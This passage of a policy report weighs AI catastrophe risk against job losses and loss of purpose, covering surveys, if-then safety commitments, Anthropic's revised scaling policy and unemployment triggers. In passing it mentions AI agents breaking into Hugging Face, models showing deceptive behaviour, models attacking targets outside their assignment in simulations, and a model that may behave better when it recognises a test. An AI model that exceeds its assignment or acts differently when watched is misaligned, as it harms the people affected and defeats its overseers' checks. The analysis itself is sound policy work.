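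| Pew, experts | 1,013 AI experts in the US, 2024 | Extremely or very concerned | 70% | 25% | 37% (less connection between people) |
| Reuters and Ipsos | 4,446 American adults, 2025 | Concerned | 77% | 71% | About two thirds (people giving up relationships for AI companions) |
| Grace and colleagues | More than 2,500 AI researchers, 2023 | Deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 71% (inequality) | Over 30% (people struggle to find meaning) |

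False information or political chaos ranks above jobs in every row, so neither experts nor the public put one of the three problems first. Most differences between rows are hard to interpret because the wording differs. Researchers may worry more about inequality (71%) than job loss (25%), but the two figures come from different samples and scales. For instance, Pew's experts all worked in the United States, while Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers around the world.

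The comparison between Pew's two groups is the most reliable, since they answered the same question in the same year. Experts may worry less because they know better what AI can do, or because their own skills are in demand. Their knowledge of AI also doesn't make them experts on labour markets.

Pew didn't include extinction among these concerns, so its figures can't show whether the public puts jobs above it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that many people would, because participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read. All of these surveys took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and opinion may have shifted since.

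### Should elected governments follow the public's order?

The best reason to follow public opinion is that ranking risks depends on values, and AI experts have no special authority over those. Technical expertise can't settle whether a death at 20 is worse than ten people losing their livelihoods. Voters also pay for the policies and live with the results. A government that spent heavily on preventing extinction while ignoring lost jobs might lose the next election, and the safety programme might then end.

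But an answer to "What worries you most?" reflects both a person's values and what they expect to happen. Suppose voters accept the earlier illustrative figures of 2.1 billion wellbeing-years lost to the long wave of unemployment and 95.2 billion lost if every American dies. Suppose they also think the unemployment has an 80% chance of happening and the catastrophe 0.5%.

1. The expected loss from unemployment is 80% × 2.1 billion, or about 1.7 billion.
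2. The expected loss from catastrophe is 0.5% × 95.2 billion, or about 0.5 billion.
3. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead, its expected loss is about 4.8 billion.

These voters rank jobs first, even though they think the catastrophe would be 45 times as bad. If they came to believe the 5% estimate, they would rank the catastrophe first without any change in their values. A government that followed their original ranking would be relying on a probability that most of them had probably never thought hard about.

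The researchers' 5% is also unreliable, so it should not simply replace the voters' 0.5%. Governments would do better to ask the public how bad different outcomes would be, ask a wide range of specialists how likely those outcomes are, and publish both answers. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence for several days before they vote, could also show how much the public's ranking changes once people have thought about it. However, assemblies are small and expensive, and whoever picks the speakers can influence the result.

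Elected governments also have duties to people who can't vote. Future generations would lose everything if humanity went extinct, and foreigners would suffer from an accident in an American laboratory, but American polls include neither group. A government could reasonably spend more on catastrophic risk than its voters would choose for themselves, just as it protects children or keeps a treaty after it becomes unpopular.

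The two orders conflict less than they seem to. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, so many people who worry most about their jobs would presumably accept strict safety rules. Ministers need to overrule the public's order only when the two problems compete for money or parliamentary time.

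## Set the conditions for changing the order

Any order chosen in December 2026 depends on guesses about how fast AI will improve and how much harm it will do. A foundation that puts alignment first may have good reason to change the order by 2028. By then its staff will have spent two years working to the current order, and whichever problem was last in the news will seem the most urgent, so it helps to write down in advance what would justify a change.

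A usable rule has four parts: an indicator, a threshold, an action and someone obliged to act. A promise to "do more for workers if things get bad" is too vague to hold anyone to. The labour ministry could write that if unemployment, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year, the minister must start extra payments within 30 days. Without the minister's duty to act, this would only be a warning, which is all Britain's AI Economics Institute can give.

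### If-then commitments for dangerous abilities

Several AI companies have written safety rules as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay the model until it does. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives an example about weapons:

1. The threshold, or "tripwire", is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no expertise, and would need a chance of success above, say, 10%.
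2. A company may release a model with this ability only if determined users reliably fail to get such help from it.
3. The company must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so well that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them.
4. A company that can't do both may not release the model or even store it.

People who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule because it requires safeguards soon if the ability arrives next year, but little more than testing if it never arrives.

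Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because volunteers would have to make a weapon, so testers set easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer: requiring the safeguards when tests show that a model is getting close to the tripwire. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build. The ability will double twice in that time, so work on the safeguards has to start when it is at a quarter of the dangerous level.

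Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. These commitments should therefore work better for weapons than for a slow loss of purpose, which people may have to notice and react to.

### How Anthropic rewrote its commitment

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, when its models had approached some of the thresholds, it released version 3.0, which drops the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three main reasons:

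- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
- **Politics.** The company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clear. They have moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth first.
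- **Safeguards that one company can't provide.** The strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to the research organisation RAND, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund also write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would have meant expensive safeguards or a pause.

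The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

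Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. To comply with the old policy, it had built filters against requests for help with weapons and activated a stricter level of protection in May 2025. Version 3.0 mainly weakens Anthropic's promises for the future. The old policy required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 removes that threshold. It keeps a higher one, AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, but Anthropic no longer promises the same explanation. METR later found that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. That sounds close to the higher threshold, though the two measures may not use the same baseline. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

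Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. That is a fair defence of Anthropic, but it doesn't help a ministry that had counted on a pause to gain time, because Anthropic dropped the promise just when it might have been needed. The people who stood to lose from keeping the rule could also rewrite it. A foundation can make its rules more durable by requiring an outsider's consent to any change, or by delaying each change for a year.

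Thresholds can also loosen in practice without anyone rewriting them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines a rule from 2020 under which companies would pause once AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour or come close, and the essay argues that companies should now pause as if they had promised to. It is easy to invent such a rule in hindsight, so the example doesn't show that any company broke a promise. But it is a good argument for setting thresholds early, before people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

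### When the measure runs out

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It is an appealing indicator because it sums up a model's ability in one number, but the best models are reaching the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure longer horizons, testers need longer tasks that the best models often fail.

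Suppose a foundation had decided in February to review its order when the horizon reached 40 hours, a normal working week. Anthropic estimated in June that horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in about seven months, by September. But METR could no longer use its tasks to reliably distinguish a 40-hour horizon from a 20-hour one, so the foundation wouldn't have known whether to start the review.

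Corrections to an indicator can also put a model back below a threshold it had just passed. In March, METR fixed an error in its method, and the fix cut recent values by up to 20%, enough to have this effect. A rule should therefore include a second indicator from the start and specify what happens when the first one fails. For a dangerous ability, the safer choice is to treat "too high to measure" as above the threshold. Anthropic did something similar when it introduced safeguards for biology because it couldn't rule out the risk.

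### Unemployment triggers and the Sahm rule

Economists have more experience with rules of this kind. The best known is the Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm:

Reading = average unemployment rate over the past three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, which signals the start of a recession when it reaches 0.50 percentage points or more. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, Sahm proposed tying automatic payments to this indicator. At 0.50, everyone would receive a lump sum regardless of income, at a total cost of 0.7% of GDP. Payments would continue in later years only if unemployment had risen by a total of at least 2 percentage points. The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, says the payments would offset about half of the slowdown in consumer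 spending.

The figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) give a reading for November:

1. Unemployment was 4.2% in September, 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November, so the average is 4.1%.
2. The rate was 4.5% a year earlier and has been falling, so 4.1% is probably about the lowest average of the past year. The reading is therefore close to zero.
3. If 4.1% remains the low point, payments would start when the average reaches 4.6%.

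Suppose unemployment rises by 0.2 points a month from December. It reaches 4.8% in March 2027, when the three-month average is 4.6%, and the March figure comes out in April. By then about 1.4 million more people are out of work than in November. April is quick for a government programme, but it is still four months after the losses began.

A slow rise would never trigger the rule. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, the reading would never exceed 0.48, and after ten years the rate would be close to 9%. AI could plausibly replace workers at about this pace, so a ministry also needs a threshold based on the level of unemployment.

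It also needs a level for stopping payments, because the reading drops back to zero once unemployment has stayed high for a year. In *Automatic Stabilizers*, Dynan and Elmendorf (2025) modelled payments that start after a half-point rise in unemployment and stop when it falls below 5%. Unemployment is 4.0% today, so the ministry would have to choose a lower stopping level. Otherwise, payments that began at 4.6% would end at once.

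The rule can also give a false alarm. Its reading rose from 0.43 in June 2024 to 0.53 in July. According to Convex Trade, a market data site, no recession followed, making this the rule's first false alarm since 1960. Under Sahm's proposal, the government would have paid out roughly $200 billion.

Economic data can be missing or revised. Nobody collected the US unemployment figures for October 2025 because of the government shutdown, so FRED has a gap for that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that employers added 60,000 jobs in September 2026, then cut this to 3,000. The first figure would not have triggered a rule that required action when job growth fell below 50,000.

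### Thresholds for job losses from AI

The Sahm rule detects recessions, whatever their cause. Anthropic has tried to write a plan for AI in particular. Its October 2025 list of policies, *Preparing for AI’s economic impact*, gave no numbers for its levels of disruption. Job losses "for large portions of the workforce" would justify help for displaced workers, for example, but a minister could argue for years about whether a portion was large. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) added thresholds in its *Economic Policy Framework*:

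| Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all citizens, partly funded with shares in AI companies; insurance against lower wages; training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; payments for people whose benefits run out; rules to slow the pace at which firms replace workers |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possibly new taxes on AI use, a basic income or public funds that own AI shares |

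The June version improves on the list by moving some ownership to the first stage. Anthropic argues that the accounts must start before disruption is visible because they take years to grow. But the step from 5% to 10% unemployment is very large. It means about 8.5 million more unemployed Americans, and a government that waited for 10% before extending benefits would act far too late for many of them. The unemployment rate also doesn't distinguish a temporary shock, which needs support that ends, from a permanent fall in demand for workers, which needs support that lasts.

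The plan also doesn't require anyone to act. It calls for a government unit to watch for early signals, but Congress would still have to pass the measures. OpenAI has proposed safety nets that expand automatically past set thresholds, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*.

The unemployment rate may also be the wrong measure to check first. The payroll gap for young Americans in exposed jobs widened to 19% by June 2026 while the national unemployment rate fell, so none of the triggers above would have started a payment. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are available and have looked for work in the past four weeks. In November another 5.5 million people wanted a job but didn't meet those conditions. If the former claims handler gives up her search, she is no longer counted as unemployed, which lowers the rate.

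Anthropic also suggests watching wages, underemployment, the share of people in the labour force and labour's share of national income. The ministry could add the payroll gap and give it a lower threshold and a cheaper response. If the gap reached 25%, for example, officials might have to fund more training places for beginners. They wouldn't first have to prove that AI caused the gap, because the places would help young workers even if remote work had caused it.

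### How late a loss of purpose would show up

Two kinds of survey could give some warning of a loss of purpose. Time-use surveys, in which people list what they did over a day, would show if people without jobs spent more time alone or gave up activities, as the residents of Marienthal gave up borrowing books. They wouldn't show whether people minded, and many retired people seem not to. Life-satisfaction surveys would show if people felt worse, but the answers also reflect health, income and family. Britain's Office for National Statistics comes closer to measuring purpose by asking people how worthwhile they find the things they do.

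National surveys would detect a loss very late. The American Time Use Survey normally reports each year's results around the middle of the next year, so a change that began in January 2028 would first appear in mid-2029.

Averages also hide losses that affect only some people. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 adults about their life satisfaction every year, and answers typically differ from the average by 2 points. The average then has to fall by about 0.055 points between two surveys before researchers can distinguish the fall from chance. If losing their purpose lowers people's scores by half a point, the average falls that far only when 11% of adults are affected, which is about 30 million people in the United States.

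A much smaller survey would work better if it compared 1,000 people who had lost jobs to AI with 1,000 similar people who still had theirs. Researchers could then detect a difference of about 0.2 points. They would have to choose people whose incomes had held up, perhaps through redundancy pay, because otherwise they would mostly measure the effect of lost wages. The ministry's rule might then require the minister to fund job sharing and places to study or volunteer if displaced workers score half a point lower for two years running. The survey needs to begin before large numbers of people lose their jobs, so that researchers know how satisfied those people were beforehand.

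### A worked review

Suppose that in December 2026 a foundation ranks alignment first, economic disruption second and purpose third. It divides $10 million a year into $7 million, $2.5 million and $0.5 million, and adopts two rules:

| | Economic rule | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Sahm rule reading | Share of simulated runs in which the newest model attacks targets outside its assignment |
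| Starting value | About zero | 29.2%, for GPT-6 Astra |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Below 5% for two new models in a row, as measured by outside testers |
| Action | Move $2 million a year from alignment to income support until unemployment is below 4.5% | Reconsider alignment's share of the budget |
| Who must act | The director, within 30 days | The board, at its next meeting |

By June 2028, in this invented case, average unemployment has risen from a low of 4.3% to 5.4%, so the reading is 1.1. The newest model attacks outside targets in only 3% of runs. The economic rule now applies, but the safety rule doesn't, because only one model has met the safety condition. The director moves the $2 million, which leaves $5 million for alignment, $4.5 million for economic disruption and $0.5 million for purpose.

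Income support now comes first in the sequence. People are losing their jobs, and the government is likely to write the income support law this year, so a grant to help design it will do much less good in 2030.

Alignment remains the largest item because a catastrophe would still be as bad as it would have been in 2026. The 3% figure is good news, but it could mislead because a model might behave better when it recognises the simulation. If the figure is accurate, it is also a reason to expect more unemployment, because employers will hand more work to agents they can trust.

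Purpose still ranks last and still gets $0.5 million. The foundation drops a planned trial of leisure clubs and spends the money on two specialists in job sharing, who can advise officials while they are still drafting the income support law.
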